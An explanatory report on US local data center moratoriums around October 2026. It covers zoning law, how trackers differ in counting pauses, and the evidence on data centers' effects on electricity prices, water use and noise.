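# Local data center moratoriums in the United States in October 2026

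## Data centers, zoning and what a moratorium is

In the last week of October 2026, three American local governments voted within two days of each other to temporarily block new data centers. On October 26, Charlotte, North Carolina, extended a pause it had adopted in June, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). San Diego's council backed a 45-day pause on October 27, according to KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). Martin County, Florida, voted 4–0 for a one-year pause, as Sutton reported in *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development* (2026).

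Each of these pauses is a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting, processing or approving applications for one kind of development. Existing data centers keep running and, in Charlotte at least, developers can still build what the city approved before the pause began.

### What a data center contains, and how much power it takes

A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data, with its own power and cooling equipment. The computers, called servers, stand in rows of racks alongside storage drives and the switches and routers that connect everything. *Energy demand from AI*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, estimates that servers take about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center. Storage takes about 5%, and networking up to another 5%. Cooling takes about 7% in an efficient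 hyperscale data center, a very large one that usually serves a single cloud or AI company, and over 30% in the less efficient ones that ordinary businesses run for themselves. Batteries and backup generators supply electricity when the power fails. The generators seldom run, but they are one reason a data center needs an air permit.

The term "data center" covers a wide range of facilities. The City of Charlotte applies it to everything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone hyperscale facility. Its zoning code instead uses "telecommunications and data storage facilities," a category that also includes telephone switching systems. The wording of a pause therefore matters, and many councils leave it vague. In *Moratorium Nation*, a working paper on pauses for data centers, solar and wind farms, and battery storage, Bommarito (2026) found no definition of the paused use in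 59% of the 348 texts analyzed.

Developers and utilities give a data center's size in megawatts (MW), a rate of electricity use. Floor area is a poorer guide, since two buildings with the same footprint can hold very different equipment. A 100 MW data center running at full load all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. That is roughly the use of 100,000 households, the comparison that The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) took from the IEA. (American homes use more electricity than most, so the American equivalent is somewhat lower.)

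Newer projects are far bigger. Slides from the IEA (2025) show that the largest data center then under construction would use as much electricity as 2 million households, and the largest announced would use as much as 5 million. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (50,000 MW), or about 540 MW each. Announced megawatts tend to overstate early use, though, because operators often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers over time, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

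AI has raised electricity demand mainly because training and running large models takes specialized processors, which draw far more power than conventional ones and are packed closely together. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. The agency expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but many more people now use AI, and for heavier work. Generating video or running software agents, for example, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a short text answer. So far, use has grown faster than efficiency. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centers as a whole.

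Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours). In the spring of 2026, the IEA projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* in November put the 2030 figure at about 1,000, double the current level, Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. This projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), so it depends on what governments have said they will do.

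Even at that level, data centers would use only around 3% of the world's electricity, but their demand is concentrated in particular places, which creates a problem for local governments. Electric cars spread their demand over millions of driveways, while a data center draws a very large load at a single site. A developer can have one running in two to three years, often sooner than a utility can plan and build the lines and power plants to serve it.

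### One project and its permits

A developer who wants to build a 100 MW data center on farmland at the edge of a city goes through much the same steps anywhere in the country. The order varies by state, and several steps usually run at once.

The developer first buys the site, or an option to buy it if the approvals come through. No public body votes on this deal unless the land is public. The idea that set off San Diego's vote was for a data center on a Navy site near Old Town, and Sitton (2026) noted in *City council unanimously pauses data center construction* that the city had little power over it.

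Next comes zoning, which divides a city or county into districts and lists what owners may build in each. The city decides inside its own limits; outside them the county does, or in some states the township. Much then depends on how the local code treats data centers:

- If a data center is a by-right use, the zoning allows it without a discretionary vote so long as the project meets written standards. Neighbors who object have no vote to lobby against.
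- If it needs a special use permit (some places say conditional use permit or special exception), the council or a zoning board decides case by case, often with conditions on such things as noise or building height.
- If the district does not allow it at all, the developer has to ask for a rezoning, a change to the map itself. Elected officials vote on that after a public hearing.

Martin County's commissioners voted on a rezoning request in September 2026, a month before their pause. The original request would have allowed heavier industrial uses in Hobe Sound, but the commissioners settled on a compromise after residents worried about data centers spoke against it (Breckenridge, 2026, *Martin County rezoning vote draws data center concerns in Hobe Sound*).

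Once the zoning is settled, the developer submits a site plan, a drawing that shows where the buildings, roads, drainage, substation and generators will go. The city or county's planning staff or planning commission reviews it. For a by-right project, this is usually the planners' main chance to review the project, and they generally have to approve a plan that meets the standards. The local building department then issues a building permit after checking the structure, wiring and fire protection against the building code, which in most places is a state code with local amendments.

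Other bodies make most of the remaining decisions. The electric utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, then sets a date and terms for the connection. A state commission regulates the rates of investor-owned utilities, while a city-owned utility or a cooperative answers to its own council or board. Connections have become so slow that some American developers plan to burn natural gas on site instead, and the IEA's satellite tracking indicates that around a fifth of those projects have started clearing land or building. Gas turbines and large backup generators generally need air permits under the federal Clean Air Act, issued by a state environmental agency or, in California, a regional air district. The developer also needs an agreement with the local water and sewer utility, and often a state permit to pump from a well or river or to discharge into one.

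A council that pauses data centers stops only the steps it controls, which are rezonings, special use permits, site plans and building permits. It cannot hold up a state air permit, and it has a say over the power connection only where the city owns the utility. Charlotte's staff plan to spend part of their extension coordinating with what the city calls "Entities with Regulatory Control outside of the city's scope." States can also halt their own permits, as Oregon's governor did in October.

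### Where a council gets the power

Cities and counties get their power over land use from the state. Each state has a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare, called the police power, and its legislature passes part of that power down to local governments through enabling acts. Bommarito traces these acts to a model statute that the US Department of Commerce first printed in 1924. Two years later, the Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* and set a test that still favors councils, under which judges let a zoning decision stand if reasonable people could debate whether it is valid.

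States differ in how much power they give local governments. About 31 apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers that the state has granted it, expressly or by necessary implication, plus those essential to its declared purposes. Under home rule, a locality may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two. Michigan gives its cities home rule but applies Dillon's Rule to its townships, so a township there has to find its authority for a moratorium in the state zoning act.

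Whether a pause is lawful can depend on this distinction. Virginia's supreme court ruled in 1975 that Fairfax County could not freeze the filing of site plans and subdivision plats, because no statute gave the county that power. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium. Instead, through a slower process, it removed data centers from its by-right uses, so a new one needs a special exception. By contrast, thirteen states, by Bommarito's count, have passed statutes that expressly address moratoriums. Those in California, North Carolina and Oregon, for example, authorize them and set conditions.

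A state can also take back powers it has granted to local governments. It can do this through preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. In 2025, West Virginia used preemption to bar cities and counties from imposing or enforcing local laws on data centers.

### Why councils pause first and write rules afterwards

New zoning rules take months to adopt. Staff draft them, a planning commission reviews them, and the public gets notice and a hearing before the council votes. Because the agenda is public throughout, a developer who dislikes the draft has an incentive to file an application before it passes. Depending on the state, an application or a permit that has reached a set stage can give the owner a vested right to finish the project under the rules in force at that time. The new rules could therefore fail to cover the projects the council had in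 mind when it wrote them.

The *Moratorium Nation* (2026) website, which Bommarito runs alongside the paper, links the surge in moratoriums in early 2026 to proposals for data center campuses in communities that had no zoning rules for them. A moratorium can stop applications until rules are written, if the council adopts it in time. Breckenridge (2026) reported in *Martin County commissioners explore options to stop proposed data center* that a developer there submitted a project of nearly 1 million square feet just before the county's moratorium took effect.

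The city council of Escondido, north of San Diego, approved a data center moratorium in August 2026. A city planner said at the time that no data center developer had applied or even inquired (Puterski, 2026, *Escondido approves moratorium on data centers*). The council used an urgency ordinance, a local law that takes effect immediately and usually requires a supermajority vote and a finding of immediate harm. The ordinance gave staff 45 days to begin work on regulations, with the option of two extensions, of 10 and 12 months.

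Bommarito distinguishes two legal forms of moratorium. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes a use from those a district allows, or freezes the zoning map, and must follow the state's procedure for zoning changes. A police-power ordinance regulates the activity itself and requires fewer procedural steps, but it is easier to challenge because a court may decide it is really zoning and void it for skipping the zoning procedure.

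### A pause and a ban

To ban data centers permanently, a council has to amend its zoning through the full legislative process. Bommarito defines a moratorium as a temporary measure that is part of an active planning effort and answers concerns the council has identified; without any one of these features, it becomes a ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. Most moratoriums last six to twelve months, according to the *Moratorium Nation* website. KPBS's *Mayor Gloria signs moratorium on data centers in city* (2026) similarly described San Diego's as a pause until the city can develop regulations.

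A temporary moratorium can become permanent. San Francisco's supervisors passed a 45-day freeze on October 6, and *San Francisco supervisors pass 45-day data-center moratorium* (Newman, 2026) reported that the city could expand it or make it permanent. Opponents of a pause often suspect that this is the plan from the start, and they have some reason to when the moratorium has no study behind it.

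The difference also matters in court, because the Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for property they take. A rule that permanently eliminates all economic use of land is almost automatically a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court declined, 6–3, to treat temporary pauses that way, since land keeps some value if the owner can build on it later. The agency had stopped development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months while it wrote a plan. The majority held that courts must consider how much such a pause costs the owner, what the owner had reasonably invested expecting to build, and what kind of government action it is. The justices set no maximum length but suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism. Charlotte's moratorium will have lasted a little over 16 months if it runs to its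 outer limit of October 18, 2027.

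## How many places have paused data centers, and the October 2026 votes

The first cluster of pauses came in Washington State in 2018, when a handful of local governments halted cryptocurrency mines, which are data centers that run calculations to earn digital coins. Very few followed until after 2023, according to Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* website. Of the about 213 moratoriums with dates in the site's underlying inventory, 10 are from 2018, 13 from 2022 through 2024, 59 from 2025, and 130 from the first four months of 2026.

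Bommarito links the acceleration to the wave of data center proposals, a January 2025 fire at a battery storage plant in Moss Landing, California, and changes in federal permitting for wind and solar farms. The data center proposals probably account for most of the acceleration, since about 207 of the inventory's 222 entries cover data centers and only about 16 cover batteries.

The increase continued after Bommarito stopped collecting data in late April. GatherGov, a company that sells data from local government meetings, follows more than 9,000 cities and counties. Its *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) reports that the phrase "data center moratorium" hardly came up in those meetings in mid-2025. Mentions passed 100 a month in early 2026 and 800 a month by the summer, and were still rising in August.

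### How Bommarito built the inventory

Bommarito used AI research agents and systematic searches to collect about 4,400 documents from all 50 states, including ordinances, resolutions, meeting minutes and agenda packets. A language model sorted 3,925 PDFs by type and subject, based on their first five pages, and marked 709 as related to moratoriums. In a second pass, a model extracted up to 60 facts from each of these, such as the length of the pause and its exemptions, and rated its own confidence. Bommarito kept the 348 records that scored at least 0.40, checked by hand that each named the right place and state, and removed or reclassified six.

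The inventory of 222 draws on the same documents but applies different rules. Bommarito removed federal bodies, private groups and repeat extensions of the same pause, then added moratoriums found through news reports and other trackers. A news report is the only source for 12 entries.

According to the paper's abstract, 222 communities "have enacted" moratoriums, but that is an overstatement. The website lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded. Excluding the pending and proposed ones leaves 198 that a government had adopted at some point, and a few of those cover only solar farms, batteries or cryptocurrency. The entries come from a little over 180 local governments, plus a few states. The inventory probably misses some pauses, because small rural townships often don't put their records online.

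Despite these faults, it is the most useful of the counts for tracing growth, because anyone can download the list and check an entry against its source.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for 2026 range from 54 to nearly 700, mostly because organizations differed in what they included. Councils were acting quickly, so the date of each count explains some of the spread, but later counts are often smaller than earlier ones.

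In a September headline, GatherGov reported that 632 jurisdictions had "hit pause," but that total includes places where a council member had only introduced an ordinance or the council had only asked staff or lawyers to look into one. By Adhikari's breakdown, 270 jurisdictions had adopted a moratorium since January and 25 had extended an older one, so at most 295 had a pause. Another 232 were at the study stage and 120 had a formal proposal. (These figures add up to 647, perhaps because some places fall into two stages.) GatherGov used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to sort the meetings into stages. The company sells early warnings of moratoriums to developers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the larger number, although it did publish the breakdown.

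Expired and proposed measures also inflated a widely quoted figure from the spring. News outlets reported that Interconnected Capital's *US Data Center Moratorium Tracker* (2026), which covers cities, counties and states, showed 69 jurisdictions in April. Deseret News (2026) described all 69 as having active moratoriums, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reported 50 active pauses and four permanent bans. The other entries were proposals, early discussions and expired pauses, so 54 is the safer figure for measures in force.

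The same number appears in two other sources. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a count of "more than 54" adopted local moratoriums from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks public subsidies to companies. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, also identified 54 in a July 29 report, according to S&P Global (2026). The July figure may be an outdated spring count, but either way it is far too low for July, since Bommarito had already found 148 in force in April.

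The National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, released its own tracker in August. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the tracker listed 76 cities, counties and towns that had attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully. The list cannot be close to complete, because the same article cites a Georgia Tech research center that counted almost 40 local governments with an approved moratorium in Georgia alone.

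Other totals cover a longer period or a wider set of rules. In June, The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* counted temporary and permanent measures since 2023. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that local governments enacted the vast majority of them in 2026. A running total like this can grow even while individual pauses expire.

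The largest figure comes from FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that maps oil, gas and data center development. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, analyzed nearly 700 entries from the group's list as of August. The entries, which Tilton calls bans, include moratoriums, zoning updates and other restrictive ordinances. Local governments had enacted 84% of them, or close to 590. A county that had added a noise limit for data centers but never stopped taking applications could be on this list and on none of the others.

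On October 7, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban. On October 18, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* cited a count of more than 300 local moratoriums from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries. The first count includes bans, but permanent bans are too rare to explain the gap. The National League of Cities found only three among its 76 entries, and Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, described most local measures as pauses while officials write standards. The evidence supports only a rough range of 300 to 500 for mid-October.

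| Date (2026) | Total | Counted by | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 69 | Interconnected Capital | City, county and state measures, including proposed and expired ones |
| April | 222 | Bommarito | Mostly local measures, including 24 pending and 50 no longer in force; about 15 do not cover data centers |
| June | Over 300 | The Information | Temporary and permanent measures since 2023 |
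| July | 54 | Bipartisan Policy Center | Local moratoriums |
| August | 76 | National League of Cities | Attempts by cities, counties and towns, including a few that failed |
| August | Nearly 700 | FracTracker Alliance | Local pauses, bans, zoning updates and other restrictions, 84% of them enacted |
| September | 632 | GatherGov | Cities and counties with a study, proposal, adoption or extension since January |
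| October | Nearly 500 | ABC 10 News San Diego | Towns, cities and counties that passed a moratorium or ban |
| October | Over 300 | SemiAnalysis | Local moratoriums |

Trackers can also classify the same place differently. The National League of Cities lists Marshall County, Indiana, as having a permanent ban, while Bommarito lists it as having a two-year pause that also covers solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture.

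### The votes in October

The table below lists the main votes from October and one from November. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the results in Memphis and Edmond.

| Date (2026) | Place | Length of pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | San Francisco, California | 45 days | Passed |
| October 13 | Milwaukee, Wisconsin | One year | Passed 13–0 |
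| October 20 | Memphis, Tennessee | 135 days | Passed 7–5; an 18-month version failed 6–6 |
| October 26 | Charlotte, North Carolina | Extension, to October 18, 2027 at the latest | Passed |
| October 27 | San Diego, California | 45 days | Passed unanimously |
| October 27 | Martin County, Florida | One year | Passed 4–0 |
| November 9 | Edmond, Oklahoma | Extension to June 30, 2027 | Passed 5–0 |

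Pittsburg, California, also passed an emergency pause in October, and Raleigh, North Carolina, voted that month too. Boise, Idaho, approved a pause on "mega data centers" on November 10, four days after the mayor proposed it. San Jose, California, voted on November 17.

Milwaukee's moratorium stops construction of new data centers and expansion of existing ones while the Department of City Development writes permanent rules on noise, energy, water and air quality. It ends after a year or when those rules take effect, whichever comes first, and state law allows a six-month extension. *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026) describes months of argument before the vote. Local socialist groups campaigned for the moratorium, and Alex Brower, a cosponsor, told the council that "the revolt against AI is happening." The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce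 and Building Advantage, a construction industry group, warned that the city could lose investment, jobs and tax revenue if it paused construction.

Milwaukee's dispute was over a developer's plan to turn a vacant Walmart into a mixed-use project with a 19,000-square-foot data center, much smaller than an AI campus. The developer dropped the data center after sustained opposition. An earlier draft of the city's rules would have applied only to data centers of at least 20,000 square feet, so it would not have covered this one. The one-year moratorium covers data centers of any size, but developers can still request a planned development, a zoning change written for a single site, which requires public hearings and approval from both the City Plan Commission and the council. The city's planning manager does not expect a hyperscale data center in Milwaukee anyway, because the city has too little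 land. Microsoft and Vantage are building theirs on the rural edges of the metropolitan area, where the city council has no authority.

Most of these votes were lopsided, and defeats are rare nationally. Adhikari counted nine jurisdictions that rejected a moratorium in 2026, including Cheyenne, Little Rock and Tallahassee, compared with 270 that adopted one. These counts make moratoriums look easier to pass than they are, because sponsors who lack the votes may never put a proposal on the agenda. In 172 other jurisdictions, residents had asked for a moratorium and the council had taken no action.

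### Region, party and size of place

In April the pauses were concentrated in the Midwest and the South. Ohio had 35 entries in Bommarito's inventory, Michigan 34, Georgia 24 and North Carolina 19, and thirteen states accounted for more than four-fifths of the total. Bommarito argues that the pauses follow proposed projects more than political leanings. Michigan's pauses began with two townships in November 2025. By December, developers were looking at at least 16 possible sites in ten counties, and by April about 34 communities had adopted or proposed a pause. In Georgia, Troup County paused data centers after a developer proposed a $9.7 billion campus that would draw nearly 600 MW.

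In September, Georgia led GatherGov's list with 45 jurisdictions that had at least begun a formal process, followed by North Carolina with 39, Florida with 37, Wisconsin with 36 and New Jersey with 33. Five months earlier, Florida, Wisconsin and New Jersey each had at most two entries in Bommarito's inventory. California had four in that inventory, and by late October Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that local governments there had passed or proposed since June. Some of the change comes from GatherGov's looser definition, but that is unlikely to explain Florida's increase from at most two to 37. Ohio may be missing from GatherGov's top five partly because GatherGov mainly follows cities and counties, and many of Ohio's pauses are in townships.

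Moratoriums are spreading partly because councils copy each other. GatherGov found discussion of a moratorium in 1,030 jurisdictions, and in 88 of them someone at the meeting cited another place's moratorium as a model or a reason to act. For example, El Monte, California, used neighboring Montebello's 45-day ordinance as a template. Local governments are also increasingly adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a project, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026*, a newsletter by Data Center Watch (2026) on the political risks to data center projects. Boise had no applications for a very large data center when it voted, and neither did Escondido in August. The locations of moratoriums in the fall of 2026 are therefore a poorer guide to where developers want to build than they were in the spring.

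None of the published totals breaks the pauses down by party. Such a count would be hard to make because many American cities elect their councils without party labels. Tilton describes data centers as unpopular across the political spectrum, and the list of places fits that, with pauses in Oklahoma and Idaho as well as San Francisco. The list does not show whether Republican or Democratic officials are more likely to vote for a proposed pause.

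Tilton found that only 25% of the measures on FracTracker's list were in rural areas, although developers plan to put two-thirds of new data centers there. Tilton suggests this is because metropolitan areas have had data centers for longer, and because rural residents find it harder to organize where there is little local news and developers disclose little about their projects. By her figures, 129 of the 474 Facebook groups that opposed data centers in June were rural. That is 27%, close to the rural share of the measures. On this rough comparison, rural opposition leads to local measures about as often as opposition elsewhere does, but there is less of it.

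The rural share also depends on how Tilton defines rural. She classifies whole counties, so a farming township counts as metropolitan if its county is in a metropolitan area. Developers build many large campuses in such places, including the ones outside Milwaukee.

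## What data centers do to power, water, noise and tax revenue

At Charlotte's public hearing on May 26, 2026, most speakers wanted a moratorium. Their concerns included water and energy use, noise, heat and contaminated groundwater, according to slides the City of Charlotte (2026) prepared for a council committee. Opponents of a moratorium said some claims might be true of hyperscale data centers but not of all data centers. Researchers can now check several of these claims against data. The evidence is best on electricity prices and water, and weaker on jobs and tax revenue. There is almost none on noise.

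### How much electricity a 400 MW site uses

Developers have proposed 400 MW sites in both San Diego and Charlotte. One such site running at full load all year would use about 3.5 million megawatt-hours (400 MW × 8,760 hours). That would supply about 334,000 average American homes, which each use roughly 10.5 megawatt-hours a year according to the US Energy Information Administration.

Few data centers run close to full load. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, notes that many operators announce 100% utilization, while industry reports put the real figure much lower. A study of data centers and electricity rates by three energy economists, discussed below, assumes 50%. At that rate, the 400 MW site would use 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 167,000 homes. A campus of the same size that only trains AI models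 might run nearer 80% and use as much electricity as about 267,000 homes.

The utility still has to plan for all 400 MW, because the site could draw that much on the hottest afternoon of the year. A project whose annual electricity use looks moderate can therefore alarm the people who plan power lines.

US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report's central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%.

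### How new demand reaches household bills

A household's electric bill covers generating electricity and the lines that deliver it, and a large new customer can raise the cost of both.

In a wholesale market, the grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs in a given hour sets the price for all of them. Extra demand brings more expensive plants into use, so everyone's electricity costs more in that hour. The increase is small until few idle plants remain, and then it is steep.

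Some grids also pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, and they charge for this capacity. PJM, the operator that serves about 65 million people in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, buys capacity at auction before the year it is needed. It bases the amount on a forecast of peak demand, so a data center can raise the price before it is built. The market's independent monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centers added $29.4 billion to PJM's last four auctions, or 46% of all capacity charges in those auctions, Utility Dive (2026) reported. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion, including about $6.2 billion from projects that did not yet exist.

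Data centers' capacity charges made up $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale power cost in the first seven months of 2026. If suppliers passed all of that on, a home using 10.5 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $110 more a year, or $9 a month. Total wholesale costs were $37 per megawatt-hour higher than in the same months of 2025, so these charges account for less than a third of the increase. Data centers may be responsible for more of it, because the monitor's figure leaves out their effect on energy and transmission prices.

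High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would bring prices back down, but so far new plants are arriving slowly. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, attributes the delay to constraints outside the market. PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030.

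Data centers can also raise other customers' bills through the cost of new power lines and substations. The utility builds them, and regulators let it recover the cost, plus a return, from its customers. A state commission approves how the cost is split among households, businesses and industry, often based on how much power each group uses at peak times. If a data center pays less than it costs to serve, other customers make up the difference. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that this can happen through special contracts, which utilities negotiate with individual large customers. It recommends that commissions review these contracts more strictly or make new data centers pay published rates instead.

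### Whether bills have gone up

A large customer can also lower everyone's rates. Take a utility with $1 billion a year in costs and 10 million megawatt-hours of sales, which has to charge an average of $100 per megawatt-hour. The 400 MW site at half load would add 1.75 million megawatt-hours. If serving it costs $100 million a year, the average falls to about $94. If it costs $250 million, because the utility needs new plants and lines, the average rises to about $106. (The break-even point in this invented case is $175 million.)

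Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, concluded that the United States through 2024 resembled the cheaper case. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electric utilities. They compared residential rates across states, but a simple comparison could mislead because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. To get around this, they used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in a 1947 federal plan. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along those highways, and data centers were built near the cable. Once population and economic output are taken into account, the plan has no other obvious effect on today's electricity prices.

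By this method, each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160% between 2019 and 2024, which implies rates about 6% lower than without that growth. Watten and colleagues also found no sign that businesses were systematically shifting costs onto households. Highway mileage is a fairly weak predictor of data center growth, but they used a statistical test designed for weak predictors. The result also held when they left out California, where wildfire costs had pushed up rates.

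In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about prices. Between 1995 and 2020, electricity prices rose more in US counties that gained more data center activity. A revised version of the paper adds that these increases came later than the economic gains. The researchers predicted each county's data center growth from two older features, its distance from a long-haul fiber junction and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these with the growth of data center revenue abroad, which no American county could have caused.

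Alvarez and colleagues used the average price that all customers in a county paid, while the EPRI figure covers only households and averages over whole states. A data center could raise prices in its own county and lower them slightly elsewhere in the state. Each result also depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. Counties with many college graduates in 1980, for example, differ from other counties in plenty of ways that could affect power prices.

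The more important limit on the EPRI result is its end date. Data centers accounted for less than 5% of national electricity demand in 2024, and PJM's record capacity prices did not take effect until mid-2025. Watten and colleagues say the effect could reverse if turbines and transformers are in short supply, or if utilities build for data centers that never arrive. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review, also treats data centers as one of several causes of higher rates and describes PJM as an exception to the more reassuring national pattern.

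Most models project higher electricity prices in the near future. Kay and colleagues simulated which power plants would run each hour with and without data centers. They estimate that data centers raised wholesale prices by an average of 2% to 6% over 2021–2025, and that the increase could reach 20% to 50% by 2028, depending on how many are built and how heavily they are used. Household bills would rise by less, because these are wholesale prices and the simulation leaves out the savings from spreading fixed costs over more sales.

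Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated how data centers would affect household electricity costs in Texas in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*. They assumed that developers finish 371 announced projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. In their main case, the summer cost to households rises by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase, and new transmission lines cause the rest. Building gas plants next to the data centers cuts the increase to 0.92 cents, while excluding data centers from sharing transmission costs raises it to 1.87 cents.

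Texas is unlikely to get every announced data center, but even if only a quarter are built, the wholesale part of the increase for households falls by less than half, from 1.12 cents to 0.67.

There is good evidence that data centers raised electric bills in PJM's territory in 2025 and 2026. Elsewhere, higher bills are a reasonable worry for the next few years, but a speaker who tells a council that data centers have already raised bills across the country is going beyond the evidence.

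### Charlotte's 1.2 million gallons of water a day

In May, Charlotte staff estimated that one large data center site being built near University Place might need up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, about what 4,000 homes use, according to Turner (2026), in *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns*. That comparison assumes homes with fairly high water use: 300 gallons a day each, or about 9,000 a month, which would put a home in the third of Charlotte Water's four price tiers. The same amount of water would supply 8,000 homes that use half as much.

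The data center's summer maximum of 1.2 million gallons a day is about 1% of the 124.55 million gallons Charlotte Water pumps on an average day. Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026) compared the same 1.2 million gallons with 11 million for all of the utility's customers. That would make the data center's share about a ninth, which cannot be right given how much the utility pumps.

The number of homes also depends on whether one counts the water a site withdraws or the water it uses up. A house returns most of its water through the sewer, while evaporative cooling releases water into the air. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that data centers evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with 12% for other users of public water systems. If those averages held in Charlotte, the site would evaporate 900,000 gallons on a peak day, about as much as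 25,000 of the homes in the staff's comparison. But peak use at data centers is often six times the daily average. At that ratio, the site would withdraw an average of 200,000 gallons a day over a year, about as much as 670 homes.

A data center's water use depends most on its cooling equipment. Liquid circulating in a closed loop can carry heat away from the chips without using up any water, but the building then has to get rid of that heat. A cooling tower does this by evaporating water. A dry cooler blows outside air over coils, much like a car radiator, which uses no water but takes more electricity than a cooling tower. Many new sites combine the two, running dry most of the year and evaporating water on the hottest days.

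Han and colleagues calculate that 100 MW of computing equipment with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day at peak. The Charlotte site will draw 300 to 500 MW, so 1.2 million gallons a day is low for a fully evaporative design and suggests a hybrid one. Meta's 30 MW data center in Forest City, North Carolina, used 4.2 million gallons in 2024, according to WFAE (2026). That averages about 11,500 gallons a day, or the use of 38 homes by the staff's estimate. A canceled 300 MW project in Apex, near Raleigh, would have used up to a million gallons a day, a third of which would have evaporated.

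Saving water this way increases electricity demand. Technology companies report that water-cooled data centers use 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. By those figures, a site drawing 300 MW on a hot day with evaporative cooling would draw 400 to 460 MW without it, when the grid has the least spare capacity. The gap is smaller over a full year. In Nevada, a mostly dry-cooled facility used 6% to 10% more electricity relative to its computing load than an evaporatively cooled one owned by the same company.

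A council also needs to know its water system's spare capacity. In Charlotte, a customer that uses 1.2 million gallons a day is large but ordinary. A Wisconsin town that received a request for the same amount had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare, and the developer had to pay more than $100 million for upgrades. In the last national survey, from 2006, water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people averaged 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. The complaint about water is therefore strongest in small towns and dry regions. It is weak as a national argument, since Han and colleagues expect data centers to take only about 1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030, even without efficiency gains.

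*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites an estimate that generating a data center's electricity consumes about 12 times as much water as cooling the building. Most of that water is not drinkable, and the power plant may be several counties away, so this water use rarely affects the town voting on a moratorium.

### Noise and generator exhaust

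Cooling fans hum day and night, and backup generators are much louder when operators test them. Residents repeatedly raise noise at hearings, but measurements are hard to find. Charlotte's slides list it as a concern but give no decibel readings. Noise levels also vary by site, depending on distance, walls and the type of fan. Dry coolers generally need more fans, so a design that saves water can be louder for neighbors.

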